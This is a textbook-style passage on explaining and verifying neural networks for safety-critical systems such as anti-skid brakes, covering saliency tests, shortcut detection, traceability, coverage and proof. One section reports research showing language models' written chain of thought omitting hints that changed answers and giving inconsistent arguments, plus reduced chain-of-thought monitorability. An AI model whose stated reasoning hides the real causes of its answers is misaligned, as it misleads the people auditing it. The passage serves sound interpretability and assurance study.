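Unlike the wheel-speed network, large networks have no formula to compare an explanation with, so researchers rely on indirect tests. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues used a simple one, based on the idea that an explanation of a trained network should change if the network loses what it has learned. They replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the saliency maps before and after.

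Maps from plain gradients changed when layers were randomized, as did those from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer and produces a coarser picture. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map however many layers were random, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained network.

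Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results when researchers randomised the network's layers. In one example, a bird was still recognisable in the map after they had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signed scores had stopped correlating with the original ones almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the input, so the shape of the input stays visible in the map. An engineer judging by eye could easily accept such a map as an explanation of a network that no longer works.

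A second test used networks trained on shuffled labels. These networks got more than 95% of their training examples right by memorising them, but did no better than guessing on new ones. Their gradients again differed substantially from those of a properly trained network, but guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image, such as most of a handwritten digit.

Failing the randomisation test on one kind of image doesn't rule a method out everywhere. Guided backpropagation failed in 2018, but passed when *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Passing is also weak evidence for a method, because it shows only that a map depends on the network, and such a map can still be wrong.

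Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often found different explanation methods disagreeing about the same prediction. The team then compared six methods on four datasets covering tables, text and images. One of its measures, feature agreement, is the share of the k highest-scoring inputs that two explanations have in common. In the wheel-speed example with k = 1, the two sets of Shapley values have a feature agreement of 0.

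For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of explanation methods agreed on both the word and its rank for fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or single pixels. LIME and SHAP, which scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that scored pixels had a correlation of 0.001. When Krishna and colleagues asked people how they resolved such disagreements, in 86% of the responses people either described an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know.

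Some of this disagreement is harmless. Krishna and colleagues found that on tabular data, gradient times input and integrated gradients agreed strongly but disagreed with plain gradients, as they do at (3, 1). A rate of change and a share of the output are different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to match. The disagreement becomes a problem when an engineer needs one of these quantities and the software supplies another under the label "importance".

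*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree more often. This would make explanations more consistent, but two methods can agree and both be wrong, so agreement alone is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

These tests assume that nobody is trying to deceive the engineer. Slack and colleagues disguised a classifier that judged American defendants purely by race, so that LIME attributed its decisions to an irrelevant feature instead of race in every test case, and SHAP did so in 84%. If a supplier has something to hide, a LIME or SHAP report that shows no reliance on a forbidden input therefore does not prove that the network ignores it.

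### Finding cues that should not matter

Explanation methods have also found real faults that accuracy tests missed. In the best-known case, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined an image classifier that recognised horses very well. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. The paper used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through the model to divide the output among the pixels. The resulting heatmaps concentrated on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag.

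The team then tested the explanation by changing the pictures. Removing the tag considerably reduced the classifier's confidence in "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". This experiment is much stronger evidence than the heatmap, although the researchers would not have thought to run it without the heatmap.

The classifier in this story was an older type of model based on Fisher vectors, although people often tell the story about deep neural networks. A deep network that the team trained on the same collection relied mainly on the horse and rider, and removing the tag made almost no difference. But *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports training another deep network, VGG16, on the same collection and finding that the tag was highly relevant to its output.

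The deep network in the 2019 experiment had a different fault. It recognised aeroplanes partly from the padding added to make the pictures square, which was mostly plain blue in the aeroplane pictures. The researchers had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this. They found it only when they used SpRAy, their program for sorting large numbers of heatmaps into groups, and confirmed it by changing the padding.

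In these cases the researchers could recognise a tag or a border as irrelevant. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the engineer doesn't know what to look for. They trained classifiers of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the pictures of one class. To check whether a network relied on the added cue, they put the cue into other pictures and measured how often the network's answer switched to that class. They counted a network as faulty if its answer switched more than 85% of the time and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time.

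Attribution methods highlighted the tag when the engineer knew about it and examined pictures that contained it. They were poor at showing reliance on the blur, even when the engineer knew about it. They also highlighted the tag for normal networks that didn't use it, which in practice would be a false alarm. In a study with 200 participants, people who had not been told about possible cues didn't reliably reject the faulty networks with any of the three explanation methods tested. Among those who had been told, only people using a method that tests for a named concept reliably rejected them.

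*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, using a different measure to argue that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. But later work has not solved the problem of detecting such cues. Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, observe that in most such audits people still look at one image at a time and assume that the cue will be visible. Their alternative, OSCAR, makes the audit repeatable by comparing regions of the heatmaps statistically, but it searches for features linked to an attribute that the auditor has already named, such as a patient's sex. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) can separate several cues in the same set of images, but it also starts from known attributes.

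Results are more encouraging for repairing a network once somebody has found the cue. In 2026, Delzer and Bender compared repair methods under hard conditions, with little data and a cue that almost always accompanied the right answer. Methods that used explanations generally did better than those that did not. The most consistent method added counterfactual images to the training data so that the cue no longer predicted the answer. Most of the other methods needed a label for each image stating whether the cue was present. SpRAy can supply these labels automatically, but it worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few images lacked the cue. The shortage of such images also made it hard to judge which repaired network was best.

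An engineer can reasonably use an explanation to form a suspicion and then test it by altering the input. Heatmaps that show nothing suspicious are much weaker evidence, because people may have failed to recognise a cue the network relies on.

### A language model's written reasoning

Many current language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, which can serve as the model's own explanation. The manufacturer that uses a language model to sort drivers' complaints could keep these steps as a record of why each complaint went to "tyres" or "brakes". Unlike a heatmap, the record is in plain language, and it may include considerations that no engineer thought to ask about.

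Researchers can test a model's written reasoning without knowing how the model works inside. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions whose answers had to be opposite, such as whether one place is south of another and then the reverse. For one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash argued correctly that a river in India cannot be south of a salt flat in Argentina, because they are in different hemispheres. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it often dropped this argument and answered "no" again, reasoning that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Someone who read only one of these arguments might find it convincing.

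Arcuschin and colleagues used 4,834 pairs of questions and collected ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model answered one version correctly far more often than the other and a general bias towards "yes" or "no" accounted for the difference. The share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to about 13% for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers acknowledge that different wordings might lead a model to retrieve different facts, which could explain some of the pattern. They also point out that a model can be consistent in this test even if its written steps don't match its internal calculation, so a low rate doesn't establish faithfulness.

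Another kind of test adds a hint to a question and checks whether the written reasoning mentions it. If the hint changes the answer and the reasoning leaves it out, the reasoning has omitted a cause of the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied this test to 12 models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for hints that appealed to consistency, and was 53.9% for hints that the user favoured a certain answer. Training method predicted a model's rate better than size did.

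A keyword search in the same study found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the working steps but only about 28.6% of the final answers. A company that stores only the final answers would lose most of these acknowledgements. The figures depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement, and Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

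The manufacturer could run this test on its own system by adding "the customer blames the tyres" to a sample of complaints and comparing the answers and the reasoning. The result would apply only to that model and that type of hint, so the manufacturer would need to repeat the test after changing models. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

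### Features and circuits inside the network

The methods so far relate inputs to outputs or rely on the text a model writes. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the calculation in between. One of its main tools, the *sparse autoencoder*, tries to separate features that share units. It is a second, smaller piece of machine learning that researchers train on the values inside the first network. If h is the list of values at one layer, the autoencoder computes a much longer list z and tries to rebuild h from it:

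z = ReLU(Ah + c)

ĥ = Bz + d

Training adjusts the tables A and B and the biases c and d to minimize |h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …). The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second, whose strength λ the researchers choose, keeps most entries of z at zero. Ideally, each entry corresponds to one feature. Researchers look at the inputs that make an entry large and name it, for example, "text in French".

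The pentagon described in the previous section, where a small network stored five features in two units, shows how this works and how it can fail. When only the first feature is present, at full strength, readings along the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. An autoencoder that subtracts 0.31 from each reading and sets negative results to zero correctly keeps only the first. But if the first and third features are both present at full strength, their sum points exactly along the second direction. The autoencoder then reports the second feature, which is absent, and misses the two that are present. No other method could do better from the two units' values alone, because the second feature at 62% strength would produce the same values. A large network has far more dimensions in which to keep features apart, but the method still depends on features being rare.

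A *circuit* is a set of connected units or features that together carry out part of the calculation. To find one, researchers change a value inside the network and observe the effect on the output. In the wheel-speed network at (3, 1), setting h1 to zero changes the output from 2 to 0, while setting h2 to zero changes nothing, so an engineer may conclude that h1 produced this output. At (1, 3) the roles are reversed, so a circuit found on some inputs may not be the one that matters for others. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) applies mechanistic methods to text classifiers that rely on shortcuts, partly because attribution methods often give different explanations of the same text.

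In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues described the ideal explanation as one that would extract the whole causal chain from input to output, and noted that none was available. This is still true for full-size language models in late 2026. Researchers can find many features in these models that people recognise, change one to see whether the output changes, and trace parts of the calculation for chosen inputs. This can be enough to investigate a particular fault, for example to check whether the complaint-sorting model files complaints under "tyres" because of a feature that responds to the word "gravel".

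An autoencoder rebuilds a layer's values only approximately, and the part it fails to rebuild may matter to the output. Its list of features also depends on the texts and the value of λ that the researchers chose. People name the features after looking at a sample of inputs, so a feature named "gravel" may also respond to something outside the sample. If the supplier retrains the model, the analysis may no longer apply. With enough experiments, a reviewer can show that a feature influenced certain outputs, but still has no complete list of features with which to rule out a behaviour.

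## Requirements and traceability

In conventional safety-critical software, each line of code should be there because a requirement calls for it, and the project's documents should show which requirement. Engineers call these documented links traceability. A reviewer can rule out many unwanted behaviours by using them to account for every line. In a trained neural network, the links do not extend to the individual weights.

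### From requirement to test and back

Aviation has some of the strictest rules on traceability. Certification authorities around the world accept DO-178C as a way to show that airborne software is fit for approval. It succeeded DO-178B, which dates from 1992. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012), the committee that revised DO-178B wanted to keep its basic principles unchanged.

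Suppose the slip rule from the braking example controls the anti-skid brakes of an airliner. A high-level requirement states that no wheel shall lock for more than a fifth of a second. A low-level requirement, detailed enough to program from, states that the controller shall release brake pressure when slip exceeds 0.2. A few lines of source code implement the low-level requirement. One test case sets the aircraft's speed to 60 metres per second and the speed at the wheel's rim to 45, which is a slip of 0.25, and the expected result is a release. Another sets the rim speed to 51, a slip of 0.15, and the expected result is no release. A test procedure describes how to run these cases, and a results file records their outcomes.

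DO-178C requires links between these items in both directions, and Pothon explains the purpose of each. Links between requirements and test cases reveal untested requirements. Links between test cases and procedures show whether the procedures include every case, and links between procedures and results show whether the team ran every procedure. An engineer who wants to change the 0.2 can follow the links back to the requirement behind it, then forward to the tests that need repeating.

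Some requirements go beyond those at the level above. For example, the developers might decide that the controller should ignore a wheel-speed reading that jumps implausibly from one sample to the next, because sensors sometimes glitch. DO-178C calls this a *derived requirement*. The developers have to record why it exists and pass it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. They might point out that a wheel that locks very suddenly also produces such a jump.

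### Code that no requirement asked for

A program can meet every requirement and still do things that no requirement describes. In *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report*, written for the US Federal Aviation Administration about DO-178B, Chilenski and Kurtz (2007) draw the requirements and the program as two overlapping shapes. The overlap is what the requirements describe and the program implements, correctly or incorrectly. The rest of the requirements are missing function, and the rest of the program is unspecified function. Checking that every requirement has a test generally exposes missing function but not unspecified function.

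Engineers use structural coverage analysis to find code that no requirement calls for. They run the tests they derived from the requirements, record which parts of the code ran, and investigate the rest. Suppose that, for an experiment, a programmer added a line that raises the slip limit to 0.4 above 120 metres per second and forgot to remove it. No requirement mentions such speeds, so no test reaches them, and the coverage report shows that the line never ran. The engineers then have to find out whether a test or a requirement is missing, or whether the line should be removed. Pothon notes that a project may keep code that is switched off on purpose, but that code must trace to a requirement and be protected against accidental activation.

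The more harm a software error could do, the more thorough the analysis must be. *DO-178C & Structural Coverage Analysis*, a page by the testing-tool maker LDRA, lists three measures. Statement coverage requires every statement to have run, and decision coverage requires every decision to have come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the most demanding, also requires evidence that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a rule such as "release if slip exceeds 0.2 and speed exceeds 3", that takes at least three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only slip too low, and one with only speed too low.

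At Level A, the category for software whose failure could be catastrophic, engineers also have to trace the source code to the machine instructions. They must account for any instructions the compiler added that don't correspond to anything in the source code.

### Where the trace stops

If a trained network replaces the slip rule, the high-level requirement and the test cases can stay the same. But the network has no written low-level requirement to release pressure at a slip of 0.2, and no weight implements one. Training plays a role a little like a compiler's, but it supplies the whole rule for releasing pressure rather than a few added instructions.

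*Explainability First!* (Borg, 2019) describes complete traceability from safety requirements through implementation to test cases as the central evidence in an automotive safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. It asks, as Borg, Englund and Duran did in 2017, what happens when a trace from a safety requirement ends in a deep neural network. It lists five places where the trace could end and suggests that safety assessors might want several of them.

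| End of the trace | What the link can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Code that calls the network | The brakes receive the network's output | What the network does, since the same code could call any network |
| The model as a whole | Which version has to meet the requirement | Which part of it does so |
| The architecture | Limits built into the design | Behaviour within those limits |
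| The weights | The exact numbers behind an output | Which of them serve which requirement |
| Training examples | What the developers wanted the network to learn | Whether it learned it |

Some requirements can be traced to the architecture alone. If the controller must never command more than a certain pressure, the designers can add a final step that caps the output, and a reviewer can read that step like any other code. This works for fixed limits, but not for a requirement about when to release the brakes.

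Linking a requirement to the whole model is accurate but not very informative. Suppose forty requirements concern braking. In conventional software, an engineer can trace a change in one of them to a few lines of code and a few tests. With a network, all forty link to the same file. Retraining the network to meet the changed requirement may alter how it behaves under the other thirty-nine, so the engineer has to repeat their tests too.

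### Complete coverage of a wrong network

Structural coverage loses much of its value too, as the wheel-speed network that computes |x1 − x2| shows. In code, with each ReLU unit as a branch, it looks like this:

```
if x1 - x2 > 0:  h1 = x1 - x2
else:            h1 = 0
if x2 - x1 > 0:  h2 = x2 - x1
else:            h2 = 0
y = 1*h1 + 1*h2
```

The input (3, 1) makes the first decision true and the second false, and (1, 3) does the reverse. These two tests therefore achieve complete statement and decision coverage, as well as complete MC/DC, because each decision contains only one condition.

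Suppose training had wrongly set the second output weight to zero, so that the last line read `y = 1*h1 + 0*h2`. The same two inputs would take the same branches, so coverage would still be complete. But the output at (1, 3) would be 0 instead of 2, and the network would miss every case where the right wheel turns faster.

In fairness to structural coverage, it would miss a wrong constant in conventional code as well. The test at (1, 3) finds this fault as long as somebody compares the output with the requirement. But other networks pass both tests, such as this one:

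h1 = ReLU(2·(x1 − x2) − 2)

h2 = ReLU(2·(x2 − x1) − 2)

y = h1 + h2

It gives the correct output of 2 at (3, 1) and (1, 3), with complete coverage. At (3, 2) it gives 0 when the difference is 1, and at (5, 1) it gives 6 when the difference is 4.

If a programmer had written `2*(x1 - x2) - 2`, a reviewer comparing it with the requirement to subtract one speed from the other would have questioned the extra 2s. Conventional software development therefore combines coverage with code review. In a trained network, nearly every unit contains numbers like these, and some only rescale values harmlessly, so a reviewer has no particular reason to question them.

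Coverage can still help with a very small network. An earlier example, y = 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), was right for a car driving forwards and wrong for one in reverse. The inputs (3, 1) and (1, 3) both leave its last two units on, so coverage would be incomplete. An engineer looking for an input that switches them off would try negative speeds and find the fault.

In a large network, a modest number of varied inputs may switch every unit both on and off while leaving nearly all combinations of on and off units untested. Many programs also compute a network as a loop of multiplications with no branch for each unit, so a single input runs every line of code, whatever the weights are.

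### Requirements for the data

Engineers can recover part of the trace by writing requirements for the training data. Suppose a detector must recognise pedestrians at dusk. A data requirement could state that the training set shall contain at least 5,000 dusk images with pedestrians, including people in wheelchairs, and that two people shall label each image. Engineers can then trace this requirement to a particular version of the dataset, the network trained on it and a separate set of dusk images for testing, and an auditor can check each of these.

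A data requirement can also be as well justified as the slip threshold. *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ahmad, Abdelrazek et al., 2022) describes a study of energy monitoring that used data on three appliances from 58 houses in Japan. Some algorithms performed badly when the meters took readings too rarely. A project could use such results to justify a minimum sampling rate, and weigh it against the cost of collecting more data. In the wheel-speed example, a requirement to include reversing in the training data would have ruled out the network that failed in reverse.

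Banks and Ashmore, cited in *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* (Habiba, Haug et al., 2024), argue that training data provides the functional requirements of an AI-based system. They identify nine areas where developers need confidence in that data.

Tracing requirements to training data seems to give less assurance than tracing them to code, because the link from the data to the network's behaviour is much weaker than the link from a low-level requirement to a line of code. A programmer can read the line and see that it does what the requirement states. A dataset can contain every image of a wheelchair that the requirement calls for, and the network may still fail to recognise wheelchairs. The network may also learn a function that no requirement specifies. For example, the skin lesion classifier learned from its data to rely on surgical ink, and a dataset could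 have met detailed requirements on diagnoses and image quality with the ink still in it. Even with sound data, networks trained on the same dataset can behave differently in use. A data trace is therefore good evidence of what the developers intended and helps them find gaps, but they still need to test the network's behaviour.

### What reviews and practitioners report

Two large mapping studies, which classify the published research on a subject, show what researchers have found difficult about writing requirements for AI.

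Ahmad and colleagues reviewed 43 papers, selected from 2,787 published between 2010 and mid-2021. Thirty included some empirical work, such as a case study, an experiment or interviews, and 13 proposed an idea without evaluating it. Data requirements were the most studied topic, and autonomous systems such as self-driving cars were the most common application. They identified nine limitations and challenges. The most frequent were problems with data requirements and decisions about trade-offs, such as how much accuracy to give up for fairness. In one study, interviews with four data scientists suggested that data scientists, rather than requirements engineers, were writing the requirements.

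In the 2024 review, Habiba and colleagues selected 126 studies published up to July 2023 from 1,790 search results. They identified 27 challenges in nine categories, with the most in requirements specification. The most prevalent were specification, explainability and the gap between machine learning engineers and end users. Another of the 27 is that requirements become entangled, so a minor change to one can drastically alter others, as with the forty braking requirements. They also report that explainability is hard to measure because it is largely qualitative.

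These reviews count what researchers have written about, so they don't show how often a missing trace has caused a fault in a product. Nine of the 30 empirical studies in the 2022 review did not report negative results or discuss threats to their validity. Many of the difficulties have little to do with opacity. Both reviews give the example of defining a pedestrian for a self-driving car. Somebody would have to decide whether a person pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian even if the detector were made of readable code.

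In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) asked eight practitioners at Daimler Truck to think aloud while writing and checking explainability requirements for Active Side Guard Assist, a system that detects people and cyclists beside a truck. In small groups, the participants gathered requirements through interviews, brainstorming or task analysis. They then wrote them as structured sentences, use case diagrams or graphs of interacting goals, and checked them through user feedback, walkthroughs or a comparison with regulations.

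Problems began at the first step, because the participants did not agree on what an explanation was. In brainstorming sessions they drifted towards safety and performance, which they knew how to measure. Those who wrote structured sentences were unsure how to make the requirements testable, and the use case diagrams lacked acceptance criteria, the conditions a product must meet to pass. By the last step, participants spent much of the discussion on wording rather than on whether an explanation would help a driver. The researchers also noted limited traceability in the walkthroughs and weak links to regulations, though no legal expert took part.

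These preliminary results come from eight people at one company, and the study did not examine traces into a network's weights. The participants could not yet state the requirement clearly enough for anyone to trace it.

### Making explainability a requirement

If a project cannot trace its requirements into the network, it can instead require the finished system to be explainable. In 2019 Köhl and colleagues proposed a standard form for such a requirement, which *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) quotes in full. The form has five blanks: the system, the target group, the context, the thing to be explained (the *explanandum*) and the aspect of it that matters.

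For an airliner with a learned anti-skid controller, an engineer could fill them in as follows:

- System: the anti-skid controller.
- Target group: the airline's maintenance engineers.
- Context: in the hangar after a pilot has reported weak braking, with the recorded data from the landing.
- Explanandum: a release of brake pressure during that landing.
- Aspect: which sensor readings led to the release.

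A requirement in Köhl's form is far better than "the controller shall be explainable", because a supplier cannot meet it with a general description of the network. Chazette and colleagues objected that the form does not specify exactly what the system has to explain. Their version also names who or what gives the explanation and what information it contains. This is useful for a neural network because the explanation usually comes from a separate method with its own faults.

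The completed form still lacks a way to test it. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) addresses part of this problem. It compares four existing definitions and derives nine requirements for systems that explain themselves, covering matters such as timing, content and presentation. It concludes that an explanation should be provably correct and should measurably help the target group to understand. Its definition also allows one system to explain another, which suits a network with a separate explanation method.

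Leue and colleagues consider provable correctness achievable because they have in mind systems that correspond to models from the start, although they accept that a model of the surroundings can never be completely correct. The slip rule is such a system. For a trained network, the only exact model is its own arithmetic, which nobody can follow, and a simpler model is usually an approximation. The demand for a correct explanation then conflicts with the demand for an understandable one. One way to avoid this conflict is to ask for counterfactuals, which an engineer can check. For example, a counterfactual might state that the controller would not have released the brakes if the right wheel's sensor had read 50 metres per second instead of 42.

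Leue and colleagues illustrate their requirements with two invented traffic scenarios, including an ambulance driver who receives live images of a junction and a suggested route, but they did not test them on people. To test explanations for the anti-skid controller, developers might collect 40 recorded releases of brake pressure (all figures here are illustrative). In 20 of them, a faulty sensor caused the release, which the developers confirm by correcting the reading, rerunning the network and checking that the release no longer happens. In the other 20, the release happens anyway. Maintenance engineers who did not work on the controller then decide whether a sensor caused each release. Half the engineers see the recorded data and the explanation, and the rest see only the data. The requirement might be that engineers with the explanation get at least 36 cases right on average and clearly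 outperform the others.

An unfaithful explanation would probably lead engineers to blame the wrong sensor, and one they could not understand would not help them do better than the comparison group. A questionnaire about whether they found the explanation helpful could miss both problems. However, the test covers only the kinds of fault the developers put in, and a sample of engineers gives only an estimate for the whole target group.

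Ahmad and colleagues report that explainability can conflict with security, cost and precision. In *Can Requirements Engineering Support Explainable Artificial Intelligence?*, Habiba, Bogner and Wagner (2022) suggest that a project should first establish who needs explanations and why, then agree on a vocabulary and negotiate how much explainability is enough for each group and what to do if it proves impossible.

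Asking why users need an explanation can change the requirement. Sporsem and colleagues spent 18 months following a team that was building a system to predict the risk of cerebral palsy from three-minute videos of infants. The team's attempts to explain the model's inner workings did not satisfy the clinicians. A simple graph of the prediction, which they could compare with their own assessment of the child, earned their trust. The researchers use the term *evaluative requirements* for requirements that let users examine an output and weigh it against their own judgement. The evidence comes from only three clinicians and nine infants, and clinicians can trust a prediction that is wrong.

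The airline's maintenance engineers may be in a similar position. If those who saw only the recorded data did as well in the test, the airline would not need the explanation. It could instead require the controller to record every sensor reading and let an engineer replay the landing with any reading changed. Conventional code can do both, so engineers can trace that requirement from its source to its tests in the usual way.

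## Verification by testing and by proof

Engineers who cannot trace a requirement into a network's weights can still check what the network does. They can run it on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the requirement, or use software to prove that it meets the requirement for every input in a stated range. Both methods work without an explanation of the network, but they need a definition of correct output, which many networks lack.

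### Knowing the right answer

A *test oracle* supplies the expected result of a test. The oracle for the slip rule is a short calculation of the slip, while the oracle for a pedestrian detector is usually a person who labels each image. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) uses the term *oracle problem* for cases where the result of a test is extremely difficult or impossible to verify. It notes that companies usually outsource manual labeling, which can be expensive.

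*Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) attributes the problem partly to systems that keep learning, because their output for the same input can change. Freezing a network's weights avoids that difficulty, but an image that nobody has labelled still has no reference answer. The problem is also older than modern machine learning. Weyuker wrote about "non-testable" systems in 1982, and engineers often run a long simulation because they don't know the answer.

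One partial remedy is a *pseudo-oracle*, in which engineers run several systems built to the same specification on the same inputs and investigate any disagreement. Copies of a network trained with different random seeds could serve this purpose. But if all the copies learned from the same photographs of inked skin lesions, they would probably all rely on the ink and agree.

Testers can also use *metamorphic relations*, which state how the output should change when the input changes. For example, swapping the two wheel speeds should not change the size of their difference. The faulty network y = 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) gives 4 at (−1, −3) and 0 at (−3, −1), so a tester can tell that at least one of these answers is wrong without calculating the right one. However, a faulty network can still satisfy the relation, for example by outputting 0 for every input.

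Some tests have an exact oracle. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) tests language models that answer questions about a mathematical model of a decision process. A program called a model checker calculates the correct answers, so no human has to judge the language models' answers.

### The gap between two tests

Even with a perfect oracle, a test checks only one input. The slip rule does nothing special at 87 km/h, but a network might contain these three units, where v is the speed in km/h:

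ReLU(v − 86) − 2·ReLU(v − 87) + ReLU(v − 88)

This expression is 1 at 87 km/h and 0 at speeds of 86 km/h or below and 88 km/h or above. If it fed into the brake command, tests at every multiple of 5 km/h would miss it. A code reviewer would ask about the 86 and 88, but nobody would notice three such units among the thousands in a trained network.

There is no particular reason for training to produce a spike like this, and networks that score well on held-out data must behave sensibly between most of their training examples. But it is hard to know whether they do so near a particular input. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked this in *Reluplex* for five inputs to a network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. Around three of the inputs, they proved that changing each number by up to 0.1, on the scale the network uses, would not change the advice. Around the other two, a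 change of 0.05 or less could alter it. Running the network only on the five inputs would not have revealed this difference.

Engineers seem to recognise the problem, which was among the leading difficulties in Ishikawa and Yoshioka's 2019 survey. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024) reports that 278 people who had worked on machine learning in practice in Japan answered the survey. The survey covered how difficult they found various engineering activities and which characteristics of machine learning caused the difficulty.

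Being unsure how a network will behave on untested inputs is a different complaint from having no reasons for its individual outputs. A reliable forecast of failures would address the first complaint without giving any reasons. The survey recorded general trends without investigating each item in depth, so it does not show whether its respondents would have accepted such a forecast as enough.

### What a clean test record can prove

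Without knowledge of the mechanism, engineers can still use statistics. Suppose a controller fails in a fraction p of all stops. The probability that n independent stops produce no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n stops without a failure, engineers can therefore state with 95% confidence that

p < 3/n

If a controller completes 300 test stops without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1% at 95% confidence. With 30,000 stops, the limit is one in 10,000. A controller with a failure rate above the limit would have less than a one in twenty chance of completing every stop without a failure.

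Testing is good enough for many purposes. If a manufacturer can tolerate its language model missorting 1% of complaints, a test on 300 complaints is enough, provided the model sorts them all correctly and they are a random sample of those it will receive.

Testing alone is not nearly enough for the most demanding safety targets. The same reasoning gives an upper limit of 3/T failures per hour after T hours without a failure. Civil aviation commonly uses a target rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for failures that could be catastrophic. Demonstrating that rate by testing would take about 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 340 years. A single failure in that time would raise the limit to about 4.7/T. If the developers retrained the network to correct the fault, the new network would have no test record.

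Conventional software has the same statistical limit. Its developers cannot test it for 340,000 years, so they supplement testing with code reviews, structural coverage and knowledge of how the software works. Much of this evidence is weak or missing for a neural network, so the safety argument depends more heavily on test results.

### When use differs from the tests

The 3/n limit assumes that the trials are independent, that they represent conditions in use, and that an oracle detects every failure. Thirty thousand video frames from one drive are not 30,000 independent trials, because consecutive frames are nearly identical.

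Distribution shift breaks the assumption that the trials represent actual use. Suppose the 30,000 clean stops all took place on asphalt, but 2% of drivers' stops are on gravel, where the controller fails one time in twenty. Failures on gravel alone then occur in 0.02 × 0.05 of all stops, or one in 1,000, which is ten times the calculated limit. The limit was correct for asphalt, but more tests there would have made the engineers more confident in it without revealing the failures on gravel.

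The remedy is to test on gravel too, but somebody has to think of doing so. Engineers who understood anti-lock brakes could predict trouble on gravel, but they have much less basis for predicting where a neural network will fail. For example, the image classifiers studied by D'Amour and colleagues did badly on pixelated pictures, and no number of additional tests on ordinary pictures would have revealed how badly.

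Testing each combination of conditions separately also takes many more tests. Ten road surfaces, five degrees of tyre wear and four temperature ranges make 200 combinations. To show that the failure rate is no more than 1% in each of them, engineers would need 60,000 stops without a failure. Some projects add a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs during use, but the monitor needs testing as well.

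### How a solver proves a property

A proof can cover every input in a range, including those between the tests. Suppose a requirement for the wheel-speed network states that the output shall never exceed 10 when both speeds are between 0 and 10. A program called a solver searches for a violation, here an input in this range with an output above 10:

1. The solver first calculates limits for each unit. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −10 and 10, so h1 lies between 0 and 10, and so does h2. By these limits alone, the output h1 + h2 could be as high as 20, so the solver has to continue.
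2. It then assumes that h1 is on. In that case x1 is greater than x2, so h2 must be 0. The output is x1 − x2, which cannot exceed 10.
3. Finally, it assumes that h1 is off. The output is then h2, which cannot exceed 10 either.

No violation is possible in either case, so the solver has proved the requirement without anyone having to interpret h1. The faulty network from the previous section, which passed its tests with complete structural coverage, has h1 = ReLU(2·(x1 − x2) − 2) and h2 = ReLU(2·(x2 − x1) − 2). For this network, the solver could return the input (10, 0), and an engineer can run the network to confirm that the output is 18.

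Proof is difficult because there are so many possible cases. The networks that Katz and colleagues studied had 300 ReLU units each, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. But the networks had only five inputs, and Hanin and Rolnick's estimate for networks with random weights implies that about 2 × 10¹⁰ patterns can actually occur. A solver that quickly rules out impossible patterns therefore has a reasonable chance of finishing, although the worst cases remain extremely slow.

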